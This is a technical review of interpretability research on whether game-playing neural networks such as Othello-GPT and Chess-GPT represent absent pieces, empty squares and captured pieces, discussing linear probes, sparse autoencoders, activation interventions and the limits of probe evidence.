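# Representations of absent pieces in game-playing neural networks

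## What it would mean for a model to represent a piece that is not there

A neural network trained only on lists of moves can learn to continue a game of chess or Othello. Such networks tend to form an internal record of the position, and researchers can work out which piece stands on which square from the numbers that pass through the network (its activations). Most of this research concerns pieces that are on the board. Researchers know much less about whether the activations also carry information about absences, such as an empty square, a captured piece or a piece that is about to arrive.

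*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) uses a chess game that begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6 as its running example. White has a knight on f3 and bishops on f1 and c1. Suppose White now plays the poor move 4.Bxh6, taking a pawn with the bishop from c1, and Black's g-pawn takes the bishop. The knight is still on f3, but c1 is empty and the bishop that began there has left the game. The activations of a well-trained network would very likely reveal the knight on f3. Would they also reveal that a bishop is missing from c1?

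The network might have a signal for "white bishop on c1" that has simply fallen to zero, or it might have a signal that rises when the bishop is missing and that the bishop's presence would suppress. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls roughly this second case an encoded absence. Both cases can produce the same predictions. Toshniwal and colleagues trained some of their models so that, after a prompt with the letter B, the model outputs a square from which a bishop can move. Both f1 and c1 are correct before the exchange on h6, but only f1 is correct afterwards. A model that stops predicting c1 has registered the change, but its output would be the same with or without a signal for the missing bishop.

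No published study seems to test this question as a whole. Hesse and colleagues, who work on image classifiers, know of no systematic study of how modern networks encode absent concepts. For board games, the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from experiments designed to test other things, such as whether a network tracks the board or looks ahead.

### How pieces go missing in Othello and in chess

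Othello uses an eight-by-eight board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, the players start with two discs each, placed on the four central squares. On each move, a player places a new disc so that a line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs, then flips the enclosed discs. If a line holds a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, Black may play on the empty square and turn the white disc black. Discs never move or leave the board, so a filled square can change colour but cannot become empty again, and the four central squares are never empty.

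*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) splits the legality of an Othello move into three conditions: the square must be empty, the disc must flank at least one opposing disc, and it must be that player's turn. Because of the first condition, tracking the absence of a disc helps a network predict legal moves. Without that information, it would keep predicting moves onto filled squares.

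In chess, squares empty and fill again throughout the game. Under *Article 2* of the rules of FIDE, the international chess federation, each side starts with 16 pieces on a board of 64 squares. Every move vacates at least one square, and FIDE's rules require a captured piece to be removed as part of the capturing move. If White's bishop leaves c1 and White later puts a rook there, the square is no longer empty, but it still has no bishop. Testing whether a square is empty is therefore different from testing whether it lacks a bishop.

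### What the networks receive

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, the model behind most of the research in this area. It is a small transformer, the type of network that underlies large language models, with 8 layers and an internal vector of 512 numbers at each step. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four central squares need none). Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games; most follow-up work uses the first. The model is trained to predict the next legal move without ever receiving a board, the rules or the layout of the squares, and it has no token for "empty".

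Chess-GPT is the equivalent for chess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer version, again with vectors of 512 numbers, on 16 million human games from Lichess. The model reads chess notation one character at a time, from a set of 32 characters, and predicts the next character. In the example game, the notation for the exchange is "4.Bxh6 gxh6". The square c1 appears nowhere in the text, so to represent that c1 is now empty, the network has to determine which of White's bishops could have reached h6.

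Such a model still has enough information to determine the whole board. As *Chess-World-Model* (2026) points out, a sequence of chess moves fixes the position exactly. The same is true of Othello. It remains an open question which facts about the board the network computes from the moves, and in what form.

Chess engines usually receive the board itself as input. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest engines. Its input contains twelve grids, one for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands and a 0 everywhere else, so an empty square has a 0 in all twelve. *RePAIR* (2026), a more recent chess network, has a thirteenth grid, which earlier models often leave out, that marks the empty squares with a 1. A signal for emptiness inside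 that network would be unremarkable, since the designers put it into the input.

The input can also include pieces that are no longer on the board. Leela's original version takes in the last eight positions, so a bishop captured two moves ago still appears in some of them. Jenner and colleagues retrained their copy to work without this history, so the captured bishop does not appear in its input.

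### Reading and changing the activations

At each step of the input, a transformer carries a vector that researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. In a slightly simplified form of the notation in Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, one layer does the following:

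- x_mid = x + attention(x)
- x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention brings in information from earlier steps, and the MLP is a small network that processes each step separately. In Othello-GPT, for instance, attention in an early layer could add a vector that marks a square as played, and a later layer could use that mark to compute the legal moves.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's residual stream activations after the network has been trained. For one Othello square, the probe has three rows of 512 weights, one for each player's discs and one for "empty". Multiplying each row with the activations gives three scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. If the scores are 0, 0 and 3, with the 3 for "empty", the probe assigns "empty" a probability of about 91%. The row for "empty" is that square's empty direction.

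Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) note in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that adding the same vector to every row of such a probe doesn't change its predictions, because only the differences between the scores matter. Scores of −3, −3 and 0 also give 91% for "empty", so a confident reading may reflect a strong sign of emptiness or just weak signs of both colours.

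A probe might also compute the board itself instead of finding it in the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about nonlinear probes, which are small networks. Li and colleagues first recovered the board with probes of this kind. Linear probes leave less room for the problem, but at first they did badly on Othello-GPT because of how the discs were labelled. When Nanda and colleagues replaced black and white with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means a disc of the player to move, linear probes recovered the board. With these labels, a black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" one move later, even if it hasn't been flipped, while an empty square keeps the same label as long as it stays empty.

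*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline that uses the record of who placed a disc where but leaves out all flips. With black/white labels, the linear probe on the activations recovers nothing beyond that baseline. With the new mine/yours labels, it recovers the board after the flips, which the record of placements alone does not give.

A probe looks for something the researcher chose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Researchers then inspect when each feature is active. In the example game, one feature might be active whenever a white knight stands on f3. The missing bishop would show up only if the dictionary contained a feature that is active when the bishop is absent. If the network represents the bishop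 by a signal that goes to zero when it leaves the board, the SAE will have no active feature for its absence.

Both methods find correlations, and a network may hold information it never uses. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene by changing the activations in the middle of a run and checking whether the output changes as it should. The simplest intervention adds a multiple of a probe direction p to the residual stream, x′ = x + αp, where α sets the strength. In the Othello line above, with a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, a researcher could push the network's representation of the black disc's square towards "empty". The network should then stop predicting Black's move at the other end, unless another line makes it legal.

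Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss three tests of whether a feature represents something, which apply fairly directly to the missing bishop. The feature should respond when the bishop is absent from c1 (sensitivity). It should not respond just as strongly to any empty square, or to White being a piece down (specificity). Changing the feature should change the predicted moves accordingly (causal role). A probe that classifies c1 as blank provides some evidence of sensitivity but does not settle the other two tests.

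### Five kinds of absence

"Not there" covers several situations, and the position after Black's capture on h6 can illustrate most of them.

- An empty square: nothing stands on e3, and nothing has stood there at any point in the game.
- A piece that has gone: the bishop from c1 was in play until Black took it.
- A piece that may come: b5 is empty, but White's other bishop could well go there next.
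- A piece that an experimenter removes or adds: a researcher edits the activations so that the knight on f3 drops out of the internal record, although the moves still put it there.
- A piece or card that depends on other rules or is out of sight: in the chess variant crazyhouse, Black could put the captured bishop back on the board as a black piece, and in poker the opponent holds cards that a player cannot see.

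A network could handle any one of these well and the others not at all. Empty squares in Othello are the easiest case. Li and colleagues note in a footnote that whether a square is filled is a linear function of the moves. Outside the centre, a square is filled if its token has appeared and empty if it has not. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) count an internal model as learned only if no equally simple function could read the same facts straight from the input. By that standard, a linear probe that finds the empty squares in Othello-GPT shows little by itself. Chess has no such shortcut, because pieces leave squares and others take their place. The same success in Chess-GPT would therefore be better evidence that the network follows the game.

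A "blank" reading on c1 doesn't distinguish a bishop that was captured on h6 from one that moved to g5 and is still in play. A network that only needs the current position has no obvious use for a record of how the bishop was captured. Evidence for such a record would have to come from comparing games that reach the same position through different captures.

Expected pieces raise a different problem. Jenner and colleagues find that Leela represents future moves, which in the example might mean a signal for a bishop on b5. That signal would represent the bishop's presence in a later position, and the network could have it without a separate signal that b5 is empty now.

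Editing a signal inside a network shows how the rest of the network responds to the change, but not whether the network produces the changed signal in ordinary play. The method of editing also matters. Nanda and colleagues erase an Othello disc by adding the direction for an empty square, while Karvonen deletes a chess pawn by subtracting the direction for that pawn. If the predicted moves change after the subtraction, the network has responded to the loss of a signal for the pawn's presence, but it may have no signal for the pawn's absence.

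Hidden cards differ from the other four cases, where the record of play determines what is there. No sequence of bets determines an opponent's hand. A poker network could at most represent how likely each hand is, and a low probability that the opponent holds an ace is weaker information than a record that the ace is gone.

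## How an absence feature differs from a missing presence feature

In a network with only a bishop detector, returning the bishop to the board switches the detector on. If the network also has a signal for the missing bishop, the bishop's return lowers that signal too. Hesse and colleagues base a definition on this difference.

### A definition based on suppression

Take a neuron z and an input x, and let C be 1 if a certain concept is present in the input and 0 if it is missing. The neuron encodes the absence of the concept, in the context of x, if

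- z(x with C = 1) < z(x with C = 0)

In other words, adding the concept to an otherwise unchanged input lowers the neuron's activation. In the chess example, the concept is a white bishop on c1 and x is the rest of the position. A neuron that stays at zero with or without the bishop doesn't qualify. Neither does a bishop detector, since the bishop raises its activation.

The definition is causal, so it is stricter than a correlational one. A neuron that tracks how long the game has lasted would be more active in positions without a bishop on c1, because the bishop has usually left that square by late in the game. Putting the bishop back would not change the neuron's activation, so the neuron does not encode the bishop's absence.

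The definition was developed for images, so applying it to board games is an extension, and the results below do not show that any chess or Othello network contains such signals. Board games suit the definition better in one respect, because a researcher can take a bishop off c1 without changing the other 63 squares, whereas removing a dog's snout from a photograph leaves a hole that something else has to fill. This works for an engine that receives the board as input. Chess-GPT receives only moves, so the researcher would need a second game that leads to the comparison position, which would also change the context.

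### How a network could build an absence feature

The construction in *What is Missing?* has two parts: a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and a source of positive drive. Let b be 1 when a bishop stands on c1 and 0 otherwise. A neuron in the next layer could then compute

- z = ReLU(1 − b)

where ReLU is the common function that replaces negative values with zero. With the bishop on c1 the result is 0, and without it the result is 1. The constant 1 is the positive drive. If the neuron had only the negative weight, it would compute ReLU(−b), which is 0 in both cases.

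The drive can also come from another detector. A neuron that computes ReLU(a − b) is active when a is present and b is missing. For example, White may castle queenside only if b1, c1 and d1 are empty. A neuron for this move could get its drive from the king and rook on their starting squares and have negative weights from any piece on those three squares.

Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron that looks like an Othello version of this. It seems to respond when one square is blank, the next square on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the square after that holds the current player's disc, which makes the blank square a legal move. This interpretation is tentative because the board directions account for 64% of the neuron's input weights, and the neuron also slightly raises the score for the middle square, where no legal move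 is possible.

Hesse and colleagues also let a network learn the construction. They generated 20,000 small images with 8 to 12 red, blue or mixed pixels each, added one green pixel to half of them, and trained a tiny two-layer network to tell the halves apart. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from a channel that responds to green. Because the network had no constant terms, the positive input had to come from the other pixels. The output averaged 0.22 on images without green, and adding a green pixel lowered it to −0.11. Training did not always converge and the researchers used the best of five runs, so the experiment shows only that a network can learn such a feature.

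Red pixels suppressed the other output, for "green pixel present", although they carry no information about the right answer. Suppression alone is therefore weak evidence that an absence is useful to the network.

The closest thing to a game board in this literature is a Sudoku grid. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an 8-layer transformer on written sequences of solving steps. Sudoku depends on absences, because a digit may go into a cell only if the cell's row, column and 3×3 box all lack it. In the middle layers, many attention heads concentrate on particular boxes or groups of boxes. Their output lowers the scores of digits already there and raises the scores of missing digits.

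By the definition above, the score for a digit encodes that digit's absence from the row. But any network that predicts legal moves must meet this definition at its output. Othello-GPT's score for a square must fall once a disc occupies it, however the earlier layers encode that information. For board games, the interesting cases are in the earlier layers that represent the position.

Transformers may have difficulty building absence features. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether language models detect missing text, hypothesizes that attention can pick out words that are present but has nothing to pick out where words are missing. Models did consistently better when the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder. Othello-GPT gets no such placeholder for an unplayed square, whereas the extra grid in *RePAIR* serves roughly that purpose for empty squares.

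### The test on photographs

Hesse and colleagues tested three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to see whether ordinary networks encode absences. For each channel in a network's last feature layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. Some patches were random, and others came from the image regions that activated the channel least.

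| Network | Mean activation without a patch | With a random patch | With a least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, covering a corner with a random patch lowers the average channel's activation by 0.30. The least activating patches lower it by another 1.74, which must be due to what they show. For comparison, the researchers tried an earlier method by Mu and Andreas that labels neurons with logical formulas such as "water and NOT blue". Patches of the negated concepts reduced the activation to 2.51, barely lower than the 2.53 with random patches. The method finds concepts that don't overlap with a neuron's activity, but such concepts don't necessarily suppress the neuron.

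The effect reached statistical significance in all 512 channels of VGG19, in 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and in 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that encoded absences are a systematic property of image classifiers. But the definition may also be easy to satisfy, which would help explain the high counts. A neuron with both positive and negative weights will be suppressed by some input, and most neurons in a chess network would probably meet the definition for some concept. Finding an encoded absence in such a network would therefore mean little until researchers knew which absence it was and whether later layers used it.

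A further experiment tested whether the network uses absences. Pasting eight of the least activating patches for an important channel into correctly classified images changed ResNet-50's answer in 84% of cases, against 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another breed of dog also adds evidence for that breed. When the researchers prevented every neuron from rising above its original level, so that the patches could only suppress, the rates fell to 8.2% for the least activating patches and 3.5% for random ones. Absences still mattered, but far less than the 84% figure suggests. Similarly, placing a bishop on c1 would both activate the signals for a bishop and suppress any signal for its absence.

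### Why the usual methods miss absences

Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input. In a position without a bishop on c1, no bishop can receive credit, so the method will highlight the inputs that increase the output, such as the king and rook in the castling example. Collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly has the same weakness. If a neuron encodes the bishop's absence, none of its top positions will have a bishop on c1, but they will also lack many other things, so the bishop's absence won't stand out.

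Hesse and colleagues propose two remedies:

- Compute the attribution for the same output on inputs that do contain the concept. An encoded absence then appears as a negative contribution. For the castling neuron, this would mean including positions with a bishop still on c1.
- Look for the inputs that activate the neuron least, using its value before the ReLU. After the ReLU, a strongly suppressed neuron and a merely inactive one both read zero.

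An experiment with skin images shows that the usual correction can miss a network's use of absence as evidence. In the training data, every image of a benign lesion contained a colourful patch and no malignant one did. The researchers applied the standard correction, penalising the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". The network then classified only 17% of malignant images correctly when they contained a patch, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Extending the penalty to the "malignant" output raised the figure to 43%, which is still poor but shows that the network had been relying partly on the patch's absence.

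Negative attributions are also noisy. In ResNet-50, they averaged about 178 for images chosen because they contained suppressing patches and 112 for random images. A researcher who finds a negative attribution still has to add or remove the concept and measure the effect.

### Why a successful probe for "empty" proves little

Most studies of board games use probes, and a probe has a class called "empty" whether or not the network has a signal for it. Each square is in exactly one state, so its labels (1 for the true state, 0 for all others) always add up to 1. For a chess square with twelve possible pieces, this means

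- label(empty) = 1 − [label(white pawn) + … + label(black king)]

A least-squares probe fits each label with a row of weights w and a constant. The fitted weights depend linearly on the labels, so as long as all classes share the same activations and settings, they obey a similar rule:

- w(empty) = −[w(white pawn) + … + w(black king)]

The constants account for the remaining 1. The rows for the pieces therefore fully determine the row for "empty", whatever the network computes.

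Suppose an Othello network stores just two numbers for a square, m for a disc of the player to move and y for an opposing disc. It has no signal for an empty square.

| Square holds | m | y | Probe for "mine": m | Probe for "yours": y | Probe for "empty": 1 − m − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Yours | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probe finds every empty square, although both of the network's numbers are zero there. If the network also had a third number, e, which is 1 when the square is empty, a probe on it would also score 100%. Better probes would not distinguish the two networks, because in both the three states are the corners of a triangle, and a linear map turns one triangle into the other. A linear probe can therefore read anything from the first network that it can read from the second.

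Softmax probes, which most of the board-game studies use, leave even more undetermined, because training fixes only the differences between their rows of weights. The table below gives two sets of weights on m and y for the first network, both with constants of −3 for "mine", −3 for "yours" and 0 for "empty".

| Row | First set | Second set | Either set after subtracting the mean row |
|---|---|---|---|
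| Mine | (6, 0) | (3, −3) | (4, −2) |
| Yours | (0, 6) | (−3, 3) | (−2, 4) |
| Empty | (0, 0) | (−3, −3) | (−2, −2) |

Both sets assign "empty" a probability of 91% on an empty square and "mine" 95% on a square with the player's own disc. The empty direction has zero length in the first set, but in the second it points away from both colours. A researcher who looked only at the empty direction could reach opposite conclusions about the same probe, depending on the set.

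Lee and colleagues subtract the average of the three rows before they compare probes, which removes the ambiguity. The rows then add up to zero, and "empty" is again minus the sum of the others. Nanda instead subtracts half of each colour's row from the row for "empty", which gives (−3, −3) for both sets, the same direction at a different length. Nanda calls this choice not very principled and leaves open how best to find a true "is blank" direction. Lee and colleagues also find that a probe that describes the state of a square with only two numbers still reaches 99% accuracy on Othello-GPT, as expected if only the differences between three states matter.

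The problem is even clearer with yes/no questions. If a probe with weights w detects a bishop on c1, then −w detects that there is no bishop on c1, with the same accuracy. "Empty" and "not occupied" may be two names for the same end of one direction. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained 243 probes for whether a given digit is present in a given row, column or box, and in the middle layers the probes made no errors. With their weights negated, the same probes would detect absent digits just as accurately. When the researchers changed the relevant directions to indicate that a digit was already present, the network's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. The network clearly uses the information, but it could be using a single signal that runs from "absent" to "present".

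This also causes a problem for the definition, which Hesse and colleagues extend from neurons to directions. In their version, a direction encodes an absence if the concept lowers the activation along it. If a bishop raises the activation along one direction, it lowers the activation along the opposite direction, which therefore meets this condition. In the residual stream, every presence feature would then come with an absence feature. Neurons give firmer evidence because a ReLU passes on only positive values. A neuron that is active when the bishop is present and one that is active when it is missing are different parts of the network, and a researcher can switch one off without the other.

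### How often squares are empty anyway

An "empty" probe can also score well by always predicting "empty". A chess position has at most 32 pieces on 64 squares, so this prediction is right on at least half the squares. With twelve pieces left, it is right on 81% of them.

Karvonen measured the effect of such regularities by training the same probes on versions of Chess-GPT with random weights. These probes classified about 75% of squares correctly, compared with more than 99% for the trained models. They did best on blank squares, with an F1 score of about 0.82, against 0.47 to 0.68 for the pieces. F1 combines the share of "blank" answers that are right with the share of blank squares that the probe finds. If a fraction p of all squares is blank, always answering "blank" yields an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 when half the squares are blank and 0.82 when 70% are. So the score of 0.82 may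 reflect little more than the share of squares that are blank. Training Chess-GPT raised the score to over 0.99, a smaller improvement than for any piece.

An untrained network still passes on its input in scrambled form, and a probe can use that information. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that probes on an untrained chess model score 0.89 for castling rights. Castling rights correlate with the move number and the form of the notation, both of which remain in the scrambled input.

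Emptiness also correlates with the move number, since an Othello board starts with 60 empty squares and usually ends with few or none. Neighbouring squares help predict whether a square is empty as well because, as Nanda notes, a corner can only be filled after a square next to it.

Base rates can also make a probe look worse than it is. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their probes at the start of each puzzle, when most digits are missing from most rows. As the grid filled up, the probes' accuracy fell towards zero. But they still scored every present digit above every absent one (an AUC of 1.0), so only the cut-off was wrong. Comparing positions with the same move number and the same number of pieces guards against both errors.

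### Tests that could separate the explanations

A more telling comparison uses matched positions that differ only in what stands on c1. An empty c1 and a bishop on c1 are not enough, because a signal for emptiness and a signal for the missing bishop respond alike to both. A knight on c1 separates them:

| On c1 | Bishop detector | Signal for an empty square | Signal for a missing bishop |
|---|---|---|---|
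| White bishop | High | Low | Low |
| Nothing | Low | High | High |
| White knight | Low | Low | High |

The last column is the exact reverse of the bishop detector's, so a researcher would still have to show that the two signals come from different neurons.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, used their own 12-layer chess transformer to compare games that reach the same board through different moves. They selected boards that at least ten of 200,000 move sequences had reached, and compared the directions of the activation vectors. At every layer, vectors for the same board were more alike than vectors in general. The gap was 0.5 to 1 standard deviations in the early layers and more than 5 in some of the deepest. The network thus mostly represents the current board. But a faint record of a capture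 in a few of the 768 dimensions would hardly affect this average, and a probe trained to tell the move sequences apart would be more sensitive to it.

Such a probe would need controls. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that two positions with the same pieces on the same squares can differ in castling rights, whether an en passant capture is possible, the fifty-move count and which positions have occurred before. In that project, most apparent matches between boards disappeared once all of these had to agree. A probe that distinguished two histories might therefore be detecting castling rights rather than the captured bishop.

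Interventions need their own controls. When Davis and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as their piece-removal edits, the model's top prediction stayed the same in almost 99% of cases, so outperforming a random vector is a weak test. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* uses a stricter control in its study of pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing its own king. Changing a chess transformer's activations along a "pin" direction altered its evaluations, but a placebo direction, for a king and an enemy piece standing in line, had a larger effect at the same strength. The recommended move rarely changed. An edit for "bishop missing from c1" should likewise be compared with edits for "c1 is empty" and "White is a piece down".

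The table applies these tests to the position after Black has captured the bishop on h6.

| Hypothesis | What the network would contain | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| No separate signal | A bishop detector that has fallen to zero | In a matched position with the bishop on c1, switch off only the neurons that detect it. The network should treat c1 as empty without any further change. |
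| Generic emptiness | Neurons that any piece on c1 suppresses | Compare c1 with a bishop, a knight and nothing on it. The neurons should be active only for the empty square, and switching them off should make the network stop treating c1 as free. |
| A specific missing piece | Neurons that a bishop on c1 suppresses and a knight does not | Use the same three positions, then change the signal and check that bishop-related predictions shift more than under the placebo edits. Games with the same board and different captures show whether the signal also records history. |
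| A stored alternative board | A second set of signals in which the bishop still stands on c1 | Look for consequences as well as the piece, such as the bishop's attack on g5, and compare with a probe that gets only the actual board. Editing the second board should alter its consequences and leave the record of the actual board intact. |

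## How Othello-GPT works out that a square is empty

In Othello, a square stays filled once a player has put a disc on it, so a network can find the empty squares by tracking which moves have appeared. Nanda and colleagues found this computation in the attention heads of Othello-GPT's first layer.

### From a move to a filled square

When a player puts a disc on A4, the network converts the A4 token into a vector of 512 numbers, its embedding, which enters the residual stream at that step of the game. At every later step, attention heads in the first layer can attend to the A4 step and copy part of its content. The copied vector moves the residual stream away from the empty direction for A4. If nobody has played A4, there is no A4 token to copy from, so the probe still classifies the square as empty.

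Nanda and colleagues write the vector that head h copies from a move m as

- PLAYED_h(m) = Emb[m] · V_h · O_h

Emb[m] is the embedding, V_h is a matrix that reduces it to 64 numbers, and O_h is a matrix that expands those to 512. All three are fixed after training, so the researchers could compute the played vector without running a game. They compared it with the probe's empty direction for the same square using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The average over the 60 playable squares was −0.862. For two random directions in 512 dimensions, the magnitude is typically only about 0.035, as Cao and colleagues note. The empty direction is therefore mostly the played vector reversed. Since 0.862 squared is 0.74, about a quarter of the empty direction's squared length lies along other directions.

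This comparison uses only the network's weights. To see what the heads do during play, Nanda and colleagues took partial games that include A4 and replaced that move with another, keeping every game legal (N = 4,569). They projected each first-layer head's output onto the empty direction for A4 and measured how the probability of "empty" differed between the original and altered games. The difference appeared in different heads depending on who had played A4, since heads 4 and 7 attend only to one player's moves and heads 1, 3 and 8 only to the other's. The heads clearly transmit the move, but this experiment does not test whether later layers use it.

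*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a research note on the same model, identifies one neuron in the first layer's MLP for each playable square that is active only when a player has just moved there. This neuron pushes the residual stream towards "not empty". It does not need attention to detect the most recent move, because that move's token is at the current step. Head 3 copies the move before the current one, and head 4 copies the move before that. Inspection of about 20 games confirmed this, but the note only conjectures that other heads do the same for moves further back. Those heads spread their attention over many earlier moves. If a head divided its attention evenly over 25 moves, each would receive only 4% of the weight, so the signal for any one of them would be fairly weak.

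### Emptiness comes before ownership

Nanda and colleagues also found that, over 1,000 test games, a probe separated empty from filled squares with 76.8% accuracy just before the first attention layer and 98.9% just after it.

Reaching the lower figure takes hardly any knowledge of the game. Before attention, each step contains only the latest move and its position in the sequence. Someone who knew only this, and that the centre is always filled, could guess that all other squares are empty in the first half of the game and filled in the second. This guess would be right for about 77% of squares, averaged over a full game. The first attention layer therefore adds almost all of the network's information about which particular squares are empty.

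The full probe, which must also identify whose disc is on a filled square, improves more slowly. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, along with the results for the older black/white labels. The rows use Nanda and colleagues' layer labels.

| Layer label | Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe on an untrained network |
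|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | 90.9 | 62.2 | – | 37 |
| x¹ | 94.8 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 35.1 |
| x² | 97.2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 33.9 |
| x³ | 98.3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 35.5 |
| x⁴ | 99 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 34.8 |
| x⁵ | 99.4 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 34.7 |
| x⁶ | 99.6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 34.4 |
| x⁷ | 99.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 34.5 |

The full probe's 90.9% in the first row was probably measured after the first layer. In the paper's notation, x⁰ is the residual stream before that layer, where the empty/filled probe scored 76.8%. The full probe could hardly reach 90.9% there, because a probe that correctly identifies a square's exact state also correctly identifies whether it is empty. Cao and colleagues trained similar probes and report 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% after the sixth, seventh and eighth layers, which fits the last three rows if each was measured after its layer.

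On this reading, the full probe has an error rate of 9.1% at the end of the first layer, although the empty/filled probe's error rate was only 1.1% halfway through that layer. If the MLP in between doesn't destroy the information about which squares are empty, about eight of the nine percentage points are mistakes about ownership. An average position has 34 filled squares out of 64, so the probe gets the owner wrong on roughly 15% of filled squares. Four layers later, its total error rate falls to about 1%.

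The accuracy of the linear black/white probe is consistent with this. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score about 73%, close to the 75% at which the actual probe plateaus. The choice of labels, which greatly affects how well a linear probe decodes ownership, hardly matters for emptiness.

The same order appears in a smaller model that Wong (2025) trained on a six-by-six board in *othello gpt 0*. The model has 8 layers and uses vectors of 256 numbers. An empty/filled probe reached 99.99% in the middle of the second layer, while a probe for the owner of a filled square reached 99.1% in the middle of the sixth.

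Othello-GPT does not work out that a square is empty by first establishing that it is neither "mine" nor "yours". The first attention layer partly separates the two players' moves, since different heads attend to them, but the player who placed a disc may not own it after several flips.

One result from Cao and colleagues is only weak evidence that Othello-GPT loses track of the empty squares. They trained a linear probe to tell legal moves from three types of illegal move, and it did worst on moves to a filled square, with an F1 score of 0.64. But the probe had to use the same weights for every square, and it read the activations after the illegal move had entered the sequence. By then the new token also marks the square as played, which may mask the earlier disc. The model itself rarely makes illegal moves. Of 1,000 games that Cao and colleagues let it generate, 885 were entirely legal.

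### A signal for "empty", or no signal for "played"?

In the first layer, "played" describes the signal better than "empty". A move writes something into the residual stream, whereas an unplayed square has no token that could write anything. The reading for a square can be simplified to

- empty score = c − k · played

where "played" is 0 or 1, k is the strength of the copied signal, and c is a constant. The note on blank cells shows this pattern for B3 in one game: the score along the empty direction is high until the 30th move, when a player fills the square, and low afterwards. The high score at the start does not require a separate detector for empty squares, because a constant is enough.

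A list of the squares played so far already identifies every empty square, so a better probe score could not show how Othello-GPT works out that a square is empty. *How High Is 0.6?* calls what simple inputs predict the floor and what the full input can predict the ceiling, and here the two are the same.

The network could hold a second, independent signal for empty squares elsewhere in the residual stream. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) took the residual stream after the sixth layer, removed the two directions that a probe uses to separate the three states of a square, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the level of random guessing among three states. An independent linear signal for "empty" should have kept the accuracy higher. But 33% is suspiciously low, because a probe that always answered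 "empty" would be right on about 47% of squares in an average game. Unless the researchers balanced the three states, the new probe may have trained badly.

The residual stream thus gives little reason to assume a separate absence signal. MLP neurons, however, can turn the lack of a "played" signal into activity. A second research note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes a good candidate, neuron 377 in the first layer, which is active when a player has just played A4 and B4 is still empty. The A4 token pushes the neuron's activation up. If B4 already has a disc, three attention heads copy a large negative signal from the B4 move, and the neuron stays off. The neuron roughly computes ReLU(a − b), where a is "A4 just played" and b is "B4 filled", so it appears to meet Hesse and colleagues' definition of an encoded absence.

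Neuron 377 also affects neuron 421 in the second layer, which pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" after a move on A4. A disc on A4 often flips discs on those three squares, but it cannot flip any along that line if B4 is empty. In that case, neuron 377 sends a negative signal that keeps neuron 421 off. In the note's 50 games, neuron 377 was active in exactly the five where A4 was played before B4. Neuron 421 stayed off in those five and in one more where C4 was empty, through a mechanism that the note does not trace. The network therefore uses emptiness to help determine ownership, which fits the order in which the probes detect them.

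The evidence comes from tracing weights and activations, and it covers only five games. Switching off neuron 377 in these games would show whether the network then wrongly marks the empty B4 as the opponent's. A disc of either colour on B4 suppresses the neuron's absence signal, because the B4 token is the same for both players.

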